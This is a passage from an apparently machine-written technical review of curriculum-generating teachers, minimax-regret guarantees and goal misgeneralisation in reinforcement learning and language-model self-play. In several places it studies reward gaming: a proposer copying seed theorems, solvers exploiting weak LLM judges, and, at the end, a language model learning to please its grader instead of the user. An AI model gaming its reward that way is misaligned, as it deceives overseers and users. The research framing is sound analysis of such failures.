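q(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄)),

where n is a running count of recent questions in the same group and n̄ is the average count over all groups. The factor q(p) is highest at p = 0.75 and is zero below 0.5 or above 0.9. A question in an empty group can earn six times as much as an equally difficult question in a very crowded one, but a question of unsuitable difficulty earns nothing, however unusual it is.

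Mishra also restarted the proposer from the latest solver in each round. With both changes, the questions covered 107 groups, and the solver beat R-Zero on all seven maths benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 81.0%, compared with 79.6% for R-Zero.

This gain depends on the 5 in the formula. When Mishra replaced it with 1, the score fell to 78.3%, and with 8 it fell to 78.8%, both below R-Zero's. The reward and the evaluation also used the same measure of variety, so some improvement in it was almost guaranteed. Mishra suggests checking with an independent measure. A builder could group each round's questions with a second text-embedding model, plot how many groups are in use, and read a few dozen questions from the largest group.

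### Copies of the seed

Some methods start each new task from an existing one, called a seed. *CompassPlay* gives an example of how this can go wrong when training a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

The method rewards the proposer for tasks that push the solver in a useful direction. It calculates how training on the new task and on a reference task would each change the solver's weights, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. In the Lean experiment, the reference was the seed theorem, which the proposer had just read, so the proposer could best match its effect by copying it.

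By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, meaning they shared more than 80% of their symbols and words with the seed. At one later check, 77.5% differed from the seed only in names. Under a reward for difficulty alone, fewer than 1% of theorems were near-copies by round 40.

Multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap with the seed, kept near-copies below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. By round 150, the repaired method had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computation, but each figure comes from a single run.

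The copied theorems all had valid proofs, so the checker was working correctly. It can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the solver learned anything new by proving the theorem. A builder who logs only the share of correct proofs will miss the copying. Measuring overlap with the seed reveals it, especially if the builder first replaces every name with a standard one.

### How far the gains support robustness

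A task can enter the curriculum only if the checker can handle it. Absolute Zero can reward the solver only for tasks whose answers an interpreter can test, and OPT-Zero covers only planning problems that fit a particular mathematical form. Training leaves out sound tasks outside these limits, even those that would be useful.

Training the proposer can add little beyond training the solver. In the *CompassPlay* rerun of Absolute Zero, the original model averaged 46.6% on three coding benchmarks. Training only the solver raised this to 55.0%, and training both raised it to 56.9%. On five maths benchmarks, which test a skill the coding tasks did not directly practise, the average was 48.0% without proposer training and 47.7% with it. The version without proposer training had only one run, so the small differences are uncertain, but most of the improvement did not depend on rewarding the proposer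 for difficulty. Proposer training mattered more in OPT-Zero, where removing it lowered overall accuracy from 90.3% to 84.3%.

All of these gains are averages over benchmark problems. Across six benchmarks, OPT-Zero averaged 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.4% of StepORLM, a model trained on some 50,000 annotated examples. But on the benchmark of complex linear problems, OPT-Zero scored 58.6% and StepORLM 77.5%. The averages also don't measure how a model would do against someone searching for problems it gets wrong. Researchers found the weakness in KataGo through this kind of search.

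The proposer and solver experiments also used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A stronger proposer might well write fewer faulty problems. In DiCode, larger language models produced better curricula, and the average return rose from 44.38 with a 30-billion-parameter model to 48.55 with a 235-billion-parameter model. But a stronger proposer would have the same incentives, since the race question would still earn the maximum reward.

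Results from coding and mathematics do not carry over to tasks without a reliable checker. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that reported improvement increases with the strength of the checker. The strongest checker was formal proof software, and the weakest was a model's opinion of its own work. The studies differ widely and the comparison was not controlled, but the pattern fits the failures above.

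For creative writing or scientific ideas, the usual substitute is another language model acting as judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Their average accuracies ranged from 36% to 54%, about the same as guessing between two answers. A written list of criteria raised the range to 64% to 84%. Even then, the best judge was wrong in about one case in six, and a solver trained on its verdicts would be rewarded for finding the cases it misjudges.

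## What the minimax-regret theorem proves and what it assumes

Almost all the evidence so far consists of scores on training tasks or tests. For teachers that aim for regret, there is also a theorem, which researchers often cite as the reason to expect robust students. The theorem is sound and covers every level in the level space. But it assumes a game that has already reached equilibrium, and a builder can verify few of its conditions on a real training run.

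### The theorem and its proof

PAIRED trains a student, a rival agent called the antagonist, and a teacher that builds the levels. If π is the student's policy, π_A the antagonist's and θ the level, the payoff of the game is

D(π, π_A, θ) = U(π_A, θ) − U(π, θ).

The teacher and the antagonist try to raise D, and the student tries to lower it. Dennis and colleagues assume that the three are in equilibrium, and that the teacher and antagonist could not do better even by changing their strategies together. They then prove that the student's policy attains

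min over π of [max over π_A and θ of D(π, π_A, θ)].

On every level, the best possible antagonist earns the best achievable return, so the largest gap between its return and the student's across levels is the student's largest regret. The student's policy minimizes this gap, which makes it a minimax-regret policy.

The proof treats the teacher and the antagonist as one player, who chooses a level and a way of playing it. This player and the student have exactly opposed interests, so the game is zero-sum and the result follows from the standard theory of such games. Let Λ be the teacher's distribution over levels at equilibrium, and let v be the student's average regret on levels drawn from Λ.

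1. No level gives the student a regret above v, because the teacher would do better by switching to it. The student's largest regret is therefore v.
2. Any other policy has an average regret of at least v on Λ, because otherwise the student would do better by switching to that policy.
3. A policy's largest regret is at least as big as its average regret, so every other policy has a largest regret of at least v.

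The earlier example with three levels and four policies shows this. The teacher proposed level 1 with probability 0.35 and level 2 otherwise. Policy B had a regret of 3 on both levels, so its average was also 3, while A, C and D averaged 3.25, 9 and 3.5. Since no policy averages less than 3 on this mixture, none can keep its largest regret below 3.

### From small regret to success

A policy with the smallest possible maximum regret may still fail on levels it could have solved. Dennis and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. Every outcome must be either a success, with a return between S_min and S_max, or a failure, with a return between F_min and F_max. The gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, must exceed the spread within each class. At least one policy must also succeed on every solvable level. Under these conditions, every minimax-regret policy succeeds on all solvable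 levels.

A policy that succeeds on every solvable level can lose only the difference between a poor success and a good one or, on unsolvable levels, between a poor failure and a good one. Its largest regret is therefore smaller than the gap between success and failure. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as that gap, so it cannot be a minimax-regret policy.

Other decision rules lack this property. In one of the paper's examples, the first policy fails on both of two levels, returning 0 each time. The second returns 100 on one level and −1 on the other, where no policy can succeed. The worst-case rule picks the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. In another example, one policy succeeds on all five levels, returning 75 on each. Five other policies each return 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which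 is a different one for each policy. However common each level is, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, so maximising the average never picks the policy that always succeeds. Minimax regret does pick it, because its largest regret is 25, while that of each other policy is 100.

The usual maze reward violates the condition on the gap. Failures earn 0 and successes earn between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, so the gap is 0.1 while the spread among successes is 0.9. A student that gives up on a long maze where the best return is 0.2 has a regret of only 0.2 there. If its regret is no higher on other mazes, minimax regret ranks it above a student that reaches every goal but loses 0.3 on one maze by taking a detour.

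A flat reward of 1 for any success solves this only if discounting is mild. With the discount of 0.995 per step that Dennis and colleagues used, a success after more than 138 steps is worth less than half as much as an immediate one, and the condition fails again. A builder can check the gap with this arithmetic before training. It is much harder to know whether any single policy can succeed on every solvable level, particularly if the student sees only part of the maze.

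### Reaching equilibrium

A finite game always has an equilibrium if the players can randomise, but training is not guaranteed to find one. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge, and Beukman and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the whole field. In the driving experiment, PAIRED's tracks became simpler while the student still could not drive them, which shows that a run can end far from an equilibrium.

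Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They think PAIRED is unlikely to converge to an equilibrium at all. The theorem's game is a table of payoffs for a finite set of policies, but training adjusts the weights of neural networks. The payoff is a complicated nonlinear function of those weights, and the minimax theorem does not hold for it.

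An approximate equilibrium would be enough for a useful guarantee. If the student could gain at most a by changing its policy, and the teacher at most b by changing its levels, the same three steps show that the student's largest regret is at most a + b above the minimum any policy can achieve. But bounding b requires knowing the student's largest regret anywhere in the level space, which is what the theorem was supposed to provide.

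A flat training curve does not prove that a run has reached equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues suggest stopping once the average regret on the teacher's levels has levelled off, but in their own experiments they train for a fixed number of steps and assume approximate convergence. Regret could also level off because the teacher has stopped exploring. A builder can show that a run has not reached equilibrium by finding a level with higher regret than those the teacher proposes, or by training the student longer on the teacher's current levels and seeing the student improve. If neither check succeeds, that is weak evidence that the run has reached equilibrium.

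The training mix can also change which equilibrium the run is heading for. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* analyses a student that trains on high-regret levels with probability q and on random levels the rest of the time. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the student's largest regret at equilibrium may exceed the minimum by up to

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q).

With returns between 0 and 1 and an even mix (q = 0.5), the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. At q = 0.95, the bound is 0.1. It reaches zero only when the student never trains on random levels, which is why robust PLR discards the experience from those levels.

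### An antagonist that responds together with the teacher

Suppose there are two levels, and the teacher always proposes level 1, which both agents play perfectly. Level 2 is solvable, but both agents would fail on it. The teacher gains nothing by switching to level 2, because the agents would score equally badly there, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning level 2, because it never comes up. All three are in equilibrium, even though the student would fail on level 2. The joint condition excludes this case, because the teacher and antagonist would gain if the teacher switched to level 2 and the antagonist learned it at the same time.

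Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can still prove that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level at equilibrium. The student could always copy the antagonist, so D cannot be above zero at equilibrium. It also cannot be above zero on any single level, because the teacher would switch to that level. If the antagonist performs poorly, the student can perform just as poorly and still meet this guarantee.

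The copying argument also limits the main theorem. If D is at most zero at equilibrium, and the teacher and antagonist could not raise it even together, then no policy beats the student on any level. So with a single antagonist that sees only what the student sees, the theorem's conditions can hold only when one policy is optimal on every level. When no such policy exists, the antagonist's policy has to vary with the level, as if it received the level as input. The proof allows this by merging the teacher and antagonist into one player, but PAIRED's antagonist is a separate network that does not receive this input.

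Dennis and colleagues also tried two versions of PAIRED without a fixed antagonist. One compared the best agent in a population with the population's average, and the other gave the antagonist's role to whichever of two agents was doing better. Both versions solved some hard test mazes but did worse than ordinary PAIRED. That fits the view that coordination matters, although these versions also differed from ordinary PAIRED in other ways.

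To test this condition, a builder can freeze the student and train new antagonists on a range of levels. If a new antagonist beats the student by more than the old one did on the teacher's levels, the condition does not hold. As with the Go attacks, failing to find such an antagonist may only mean that the new ones were poor.

### Measured regret and true regret

Robust PLR needs no antagonist, but its guarantee assumes that scores match regret. If every level's score is within η of its true regret, the highest-scoring level has regret within 2η of the maximum, so the guarantee loosens by at most 2η. In the earlier comparison of scores, positive value loss gave 0 to a solvable level whose true regret was 1. With returns between 0 and 1, an error that large leaves no guarantee.

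The theorem assumes that no level the teacher neglected has higher regret than the ones it chose, so applying it requires an upper bound on the neglected levels' regret. The inequality from which Mead and colleagues derive maximised negative advantage gives only a lower bound, even with an exact value function and no randomness, so better estimates would not be enough.

Some methods, including DiCode, drop regret because computing it exactly requires the optimal policy. Mitsides and colleagues chose learnability for DiCode instead. That may be better for training, but the theorem no longer applies, since a solvable level that the student always fails has maximum regret and zero learnability.

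*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures regret with hints. A language model writes a training environment as a program, along with a hint, and then attempts the task with and without the hint. The difference in average return is the measured regret, which is also the model's reward for designing the environment. The model gets no reward for an impossible environment, because no hint helps. At 30 billion parameters, the method scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight held-out benchmarks than training on the best fixed set of environments.

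Liu and colleagues also prove that, at any equilibrium of an idealised version of this game, the model performs optimally without hints on every valid environment. The proof makes two strong assumptions:

- Any policy, however weak, becomes optimal as soon as it reads the hint. If a real hint is too vague to help on a hard task, the measured regret is zero although the true regret is large, so the designer gets no reward for proposing that task.
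- One policy can match the hinted performance everywhere without hints. This fails if the hint reveals a secret number that the player has no way to work out. The gap then stays open however long the model trains.

The designer's instructions for single-turn puzzles forbid hidden information, but the sample game in its instructions for longer tasks includes a hidden price trend. The proof also treats the hints as fixed, but in practice the designer writes them and gets more reward when they help the model more. A builder can at least test the assumption about hints on environments with known solutions by checking that the model nearly always succeeds with the hint.

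Outside simple mazes, a builder can compare scores with true regret only on a sample of levels, by training a specialist on each.

### Levels and rewards at deployment

The theorem covers only levels in the level space. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, the teacher could place at most 50 blocks, so the theorem does not cover a maze with 60, however easy that maze is. In their experiment with the one-legged robot, the teacher controlled extra forces on the joints, but the tests changed the robot's mass and the friction. PAIRED's good result on those tests is useful evidence of generalisation, but the theorem does not predict it.

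The guarantee is unusually strong within the level space. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that observes the whole level, so zero regret on every level is possible. If the policy's regret is at most ε on every level, its average return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution over the level space, because its average regret is also at most ε. Domain randomisation gives no such guarantee, since a good average return can become poor when hard levels become more common. If the teacher finds only approximately the worst levels, the bound loosens in proportion to how far their regret falls short of the maximum.

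The reward also has to stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training reward remains reliable even on rare levels. If the reward ignores collisions, a robot can have zero regret and still hit the walls.

A builder can often check whether the generator could produce a particular maze. For a physical robot, the generator can never produce the exact environment the robot will face, because no simulator setting reproduces the real world. The builder then has to argue that the difference is small, and the theorem does not help with that.

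### When regret cannot fall far enough

Even if all the other conditions hold, the smallest possible maximum regret may be too large to be useful. In an example from Monette and colleagues, returns lie between 0 and 1, and hidden information limits the student to 0.7 on a level where a policy built for that level would earn 1. The student's regret on that level cannot fall below 0.3, however long it trains.

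If 0.3 is also the smallest possible maximum, any policy with a regret of 0.3 or less on every other level is a minimax-regret policy. Such a policy could fail a quarter of its attempts on every ordinary maze, with a regret of 0.25, and still qualify. The teacher keeps choosing the level with a regret of 0.3 because no other level has a regret as high. The student has nothing more to learn there and rarely sees the mazes on which it could improve.

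Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation and demonstrated it in several environments, using exact regret to rule out poor estimates as the cause. One environment mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones where the student could not see which arm held the goal. The reward was 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing averaged 0 and left a regret of 1. The reward in the ordinary mazes was at most 0.9, so a student that never solved any of them would still have a minimax-regret policy. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the T-shaped mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes.

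Another environment had 64 levers. Pulling the correct one earned 1 and pulling any other earned −1. The teacher could hide which lever was correct, which multiplied these rewards by ten. Guessing when the answer is hidden gives an average regret of about 19.7, while regret when it is visible can never exceed 2. Students trained with Robust PLR almost never saw the answer during training and failed to use it when it was visible, but they still satisfied the minimax-regret criterion.

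The effect is not always this severe. When the teacher could blindfold the student, robust PLR trained almost exclusively on blindfolded levels, but its students still solved many test mazes with normal sight. Beukman and colleagues say that stagnation has not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can do well on all of a benchmark's levels and partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

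To test whether missing information is keeping the student's regret high, a developer can give a copy of the student the hidden information, such as a full map, and train both on the levels the teacher chooses most often. If only the copy's regret falls, the missing information is the likely cause.

### ReMiDi

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is to solve a series of games instead of one. Their method, ReMiDi, works as follows:

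1. Train the student and teacher to equilibrium in the ordinary minimax-regret game.
2. Freeze the student's behaviour for every sequence of observations that could occur on the levels the teacher chose.
3. Remove those levels and play the game again on the rest. The student may change its behaviour only where its observations show that it is not on one of the removed levels.
4. Repeat until every level has appeared in some round.

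In the example with a regret of 0.3, the first round deals with the capped level, and the second can work on the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the student keeps its minimax-regret guarantee, that its regret on earlier levels does not change, and that no new round raises its largest regret on the remaining levels. The student may not reach the smallest possible regret on those levels, because its earlier behaviour is frozen. If an ordinary maze looks like a capped level for the first few steps, the student has to begin it the same way.

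With ReMiDi, students solved more of the ordinary mazes and always pulled the correct lever when they could see it. On four simulated robots, where some levels required an action the student could not know, students trained with ReMiDi also did much better at ordinary walking. The half-cheetah robot scored 321 with ReMiDi and −19 with robust PLR.

The conditions are harder to meet than PAIRED's, since every round has to reach equilibrium. The proofs cover only finite, discrete environments. The algorithm also has to check whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. In the worst case there are as many rounds as levels, so in practice the researchers stop after a small number, such as four.

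### A version that provably converges

Monette and colleagues offer the best answer to the objection that training may never reach equilibrium. They change the game so that they can prove convergence. Their teacher does not build levels. It chooses from a fixed list of N levels and gives each a probability yᵢ, and the game becomes

min over π of max over y of [Σᵢ yᵢ Regret(π, θᵢ) − α Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ].

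The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the teacher's choices, which is highest when all the levels are equally likely. α sets the weight of this entropy.

Without the entropy term, the teacher's best reply is to put all its probability on the level with the highest regret. If two levels have regrets of 0.50 and 0.51, the second gets all the probability, and a tiny change in the student can move it all to the first. With the entropy term, the teacher always has exactly one best reply, which gives each level a probability proportional to exp(regret/α). For α = 0.05, the two levels get 45% and 55%, and these probabilities change smoothly as the student changes.

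The teacher also learns much faster than the student, so it stays close to this best reply while the student follows the gradient. In the maze experiments, the teacher's step size was 0.1 and the student's was 0.001. The proof builds on a general result in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019). The bound on the number of noisy gradient evaluations needed to reach a tolerance ε grows as 1/ε⁴ with a term like the entropy and as 1/ε⁸ without one.

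Monette and colleagues prove that training converges, rather than assuming it, for regret and for other scores where the student and teacher have opposed interests. No earlier method in this line of work had such a proof, but the solution that training reaches is weaker than the equilibrium in PAIRED's theorem.

The theorem guarantees that at some point in the run, the student reaches a policy where the gradient of the objective is smaller than ε. Suppose a maze needs ten correct turns in a row, and the student makes each one correctly with probability 0.2. It succeeds about once in ten million attempts, so its regret is almost 1. If that probability is the policy's only parameter, the student can still meet the convergence criterion, because the gradient is only about 0.000005. A small improvement in each turn barely changes the chance of getting all ten right.

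PAIRED's theorem requires that no other policy, however different, would do better. A guarantee that neither player can gain much by making a small change to its policy does not meet this requirement, so it cannot be combined with the theorem to bound the worst-case regret.

Even with a perfect solution to the modified game, the student's largest regret could exceed the minimum by up to α log N, because the entropy term can add that much to the objective. With α = 0.05 and the 4,000 levels used for mazes, this is 0.41 on returns that run from 0 to 1. The guarantee would also cover only those 4,000 levels.

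Monette and colleagues acknowledge that their practical algorithm, NCC, departs from the proof's assumptions. The proof requires a fixed list of levels, simple gradient steps, a smooth network and a score such as exact regret. NCC often replaces low-scoring levels with new ones and trains with PPO and an adaptive optimiser. It also allows other scores, including learnability, for which the paper has no convergence proof. The researchers made these changes because the strict version performed worse.

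In ordinary mazes, where exact regret could be calculated, NCC had a much better CVaR than any other method tested. That is a good reason to try NCC, though the evidence comes from the test, not the theorem. NCC's largest improvement in success rate was in XLand-Minigrid, and that improvement depended on using learnability. The listed settings for that environment also set α to zero, which removes the entropy term.

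### Guarantees by method

Goal GAN and POET have no robustness theorem. The theorems that exist for other methods usually hold only at an equilibrium, and nobody has shown that training reaches it.

| Method | What it favours | Theorem about the student | Conditions | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Nothing, since levels are random | None for the worst case | – | Performance on any particular level |
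| Goal GAN | Goals with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | None | – | Success on every goal, or after any change to the environment |
| POET | New courses that some agent can partly cross | None | – | Whether any agent can cross courses other than its own |
| Asymmetric self-play | Tasks that take Bob longer than Alice | Bob takes the shortest route between every two states | Equilibrium; finite, deterministic environment; lookup tables as policies | Any guarantee for neural networks |
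| Sampling for Learnability, DiCode | High p(1 − p) | None | – | Performance on solvable levels where the student always fails |
| PAIRED | A large gap between antagonist and student | Minimax regret | Equilibrium; teacher and antagonist respond jointly | That training gets there, and that the remaining regret is small |
| Robust PLR | High estimated regret | Minimax regret | Equilibrium; scores equal true regret; no training on random levels | That training gets there, and that the scores are accurate |
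| ReMiDi | High regret on the levels that remain | Minimax regret, with no increase in the largest regret on remaining levels | Equilibrium in every round; finite environment; known observation sequences | Convergence, and the effect of stopping after a few rounds |
| SPADE | A large benefit from the hint | Zero regret on every valid environment | Equilibrium; perfect hints; one policy that can do without them | Convergence, and that real hints are good enough |
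| NCC | High regret, spread over many levels | Training reaches a near-zero gradient | Exact regret; fixed list of levels; smooth network; simple gradient steps | Any bound on worst-case regret, and anything about levels not on the list |

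## Checking that the agent learned the intended goal

Suppose a developer trains a simulated mouse to find cheese in random mazes, and the maze generator nearly always puts the cheese in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner will earn almost as much reward as one that learns to go to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the mouse that learned to go to the corner will still find its way around unfamiliar walls, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese.

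Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. A test that changed the walls and the starting point but left the cheese in the corner would miss the problem.

The reward is correct here, since the mouse earns it only by reaching the cheese. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect version of the intended one, as a separate problem.

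### Coins, corners and yellow gems

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, they trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The levels varied in other ways, and the agents learned to get past enemies and obstacles. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

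The problem was harder to correct in a similar maze. The researchers placed the goal at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developer wanted the agents to seek lines or yellow things, and training had not distinguished between those goals.

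It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences. But shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, the opposite of the result with the gem.

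A builder can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by scoring the agent on both the intended goal and the suspected wrong one. A mouse that rarely finds the cheese but reliably reaches the corner has the wrong goal, while one that reaches neither has lost its skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. Reading the tree showed that the policy suited only its training layout, where the goal and some lava never moved. In changed layouts, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but under Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a loss of capability.

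### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse the problem by sorting levels according to whether they separate the intended goal from the proxy goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are like this.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the intended one. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are like this for some C.

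Training on a non-distinguishing level gives the student no reason to abandon the proxy goal. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share at deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing and returns between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems for students that observe the whole level:

1. Suppose training guarantees only an average return within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε. Then some policy meets that standard but pursues the proxy goal perfectly at deployment, where it loses more than βC on average.
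2. A policy within ε of minimax regret has the guarantee described earlier: its average return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution over the level space.

Suppose 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from going to the corner, and training is accurate to within 0.02. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels, or 0.01 on average across training, so it counts as nearly optimal. If it loses more than 0.5 on each of 90% of deployment levels, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.45. A policy within 0.02 of minimax regret loses at most 0.02 on average, however common those levels become.

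The first theorem shows only that the failure is possible. Other policies within 0.02 of the best average do go to the cheese, and which one training finds depends on what the network learns most easily. More accurate training can also help. Training to within 0.005 of the best average would rule out a policy that loses more than 0.5 on 1% of levels, because such a policy loses more than 0.005 on average.

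The second theorem holds because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so a regret-seeking teacher will choose those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best average under every distribution is within ε of minimax regret.

Like the equilibrium theorem, these results describe an ideal that training may not reach. The second guarantee also weakens when the student sees only part of the level. The bound on the loss then grows by the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest average regret any policy could achieve on the deployment levels. If these two values are 0.3 and 0, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.32. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like the one in Beukman and colleagues' ReMiDi.

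### Testing the theory on mice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze that the agent could see in full:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that overvalues keys wastes time on spares.

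The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL, two regret-based methods that store and replay levels. Each regret-based method used either exact regret, computed by searching the maze, or an estimate, calculated as the best return ever recorded on a level minus the student's current average return on that level. ACCEL's edits could not turn one type of level into the other.

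With domain randomisation, mice pursued the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The mice that pursued the proxy goal had not lost their skills, since they did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the test levels.

The regret-based methods usually learned the intended goal from much smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned it at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Robust PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of these methods, while ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero. At 0.001%, the paper's settings imply that the generator gave ACCEL only about 16 distinguishing levels in a Cheese in the Corner run, though ACCEL could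 then create more by editing them. Domain randomisation at 1% would have trained on more than 15,000 such levels, but it still failed to learn the intended goal.

Regret-based runs took about twice as long, because the teacher also has to play levels that it does not train on. But training domain randomisation for longer did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended it from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. It gradually stopped failing at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

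Agents performed badly even on ordinary levels when the teacher selected levels for low return instead of high regret. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes this teacher stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary mazes.

The exact thresholds aren't general rules. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the proxy goal easier to learn by giving the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even at small shares.

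A policy with a good average could still fail in some cases. For one policy from each training setup, the researchers kept the walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some policies had blind spots, cheese positions where the mouse did badly although it succeeded elsewhere. Developers can map performance this way for any agent whose goal has a position.

### Why Keys and Chests was an exception

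In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation, and its teacher did not favour levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. ACCEL did well with exact regret, so the poor result was due to the estimate.

The weakness is easy to see in a simpler maze. Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese. Its best recorded return and its average return are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is close to 1. A single success would raise the estimate to nearly 1, and in a small maze the mouse may well reach the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a high return is much less likely to occur by chance in the distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests, because chests are scarce there. They suggest that ACCEL's edits made the problem worse by giving the teacher more freedom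 to choose levels using a bad estimate.

Other scores could miss the same levels. Learnability and the improved regret score from Mead and colleagues are both zero wherever the student never succeeds. Even if the mouse reaches the cheese by accident 5% of the time, learnability is only 0.0475 out of a possible 0.25, while regret is about 0.95. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

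A builder can check whether the student learned the wrong goal, and whether the teacher will correct it, by making a few hundred levels where the suspected goals require different behavior. The builder then compares the teacher's scores for these levels with its scores for ordinary levels. If the student fails on the new levels and they don't score higher than ordinary ones, the teacher will not correct the goal.

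### Making sure the right levels can appear

A teacher can choose only levels that it can produce. When neither the generator nor ACCEL's edits could produce levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal, ACCEL's mice also learned the proxy goal. When the edits could place the cheese anywhere, ACCEL found distinguishing levels by itself, and its mice learned the intended goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general version of this limit. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation. If we know only that a training procedure produces a capable agent that does well on the intended goal in training, we can't rule out that the agent pursues the other goal.

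The generator has to be able to separate the reward from the features that usually accompany it, such as position, colour or a nearby object. A practical first step is to list these features and check that the generator can vary each one separately. The builder doesn't have to know which proxy goal the student might learn.

The timing of these levels may also matter. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. These agents were trained on two different goals, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a curriculum with one goal. Still, it is a reason to separate the likely goals from the start. Otherwise, a curriculum that begins with very simple levels, as ACCEL's often does,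 could reinforce a proxy goal before the teacher can correct it.

### When the reward cannot tell the goals apart

The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct on rare levels, which here are the distinguishing ones. Suppose the developer expected the cheese to be in the corner and put a sensor there that rewards the mouse for arriving. When the cheese is moved, the sensor still gives the reward in the corner. A mouse that goes there has zero measured regret, so a regret-based teacher won't favor that maze.

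The hardest proxy goal to detect is the reward itself. A language model might learn to give whatever answer it predicts its grader will prefer, rather than what the user wants. If it does this perfectly, it gets the highest possible reward on every task, even when the grader is wrong, so its measured regret is always zero. A curriculum that relies on the same grader therefore cannot find a level that reveals the wrong goal.

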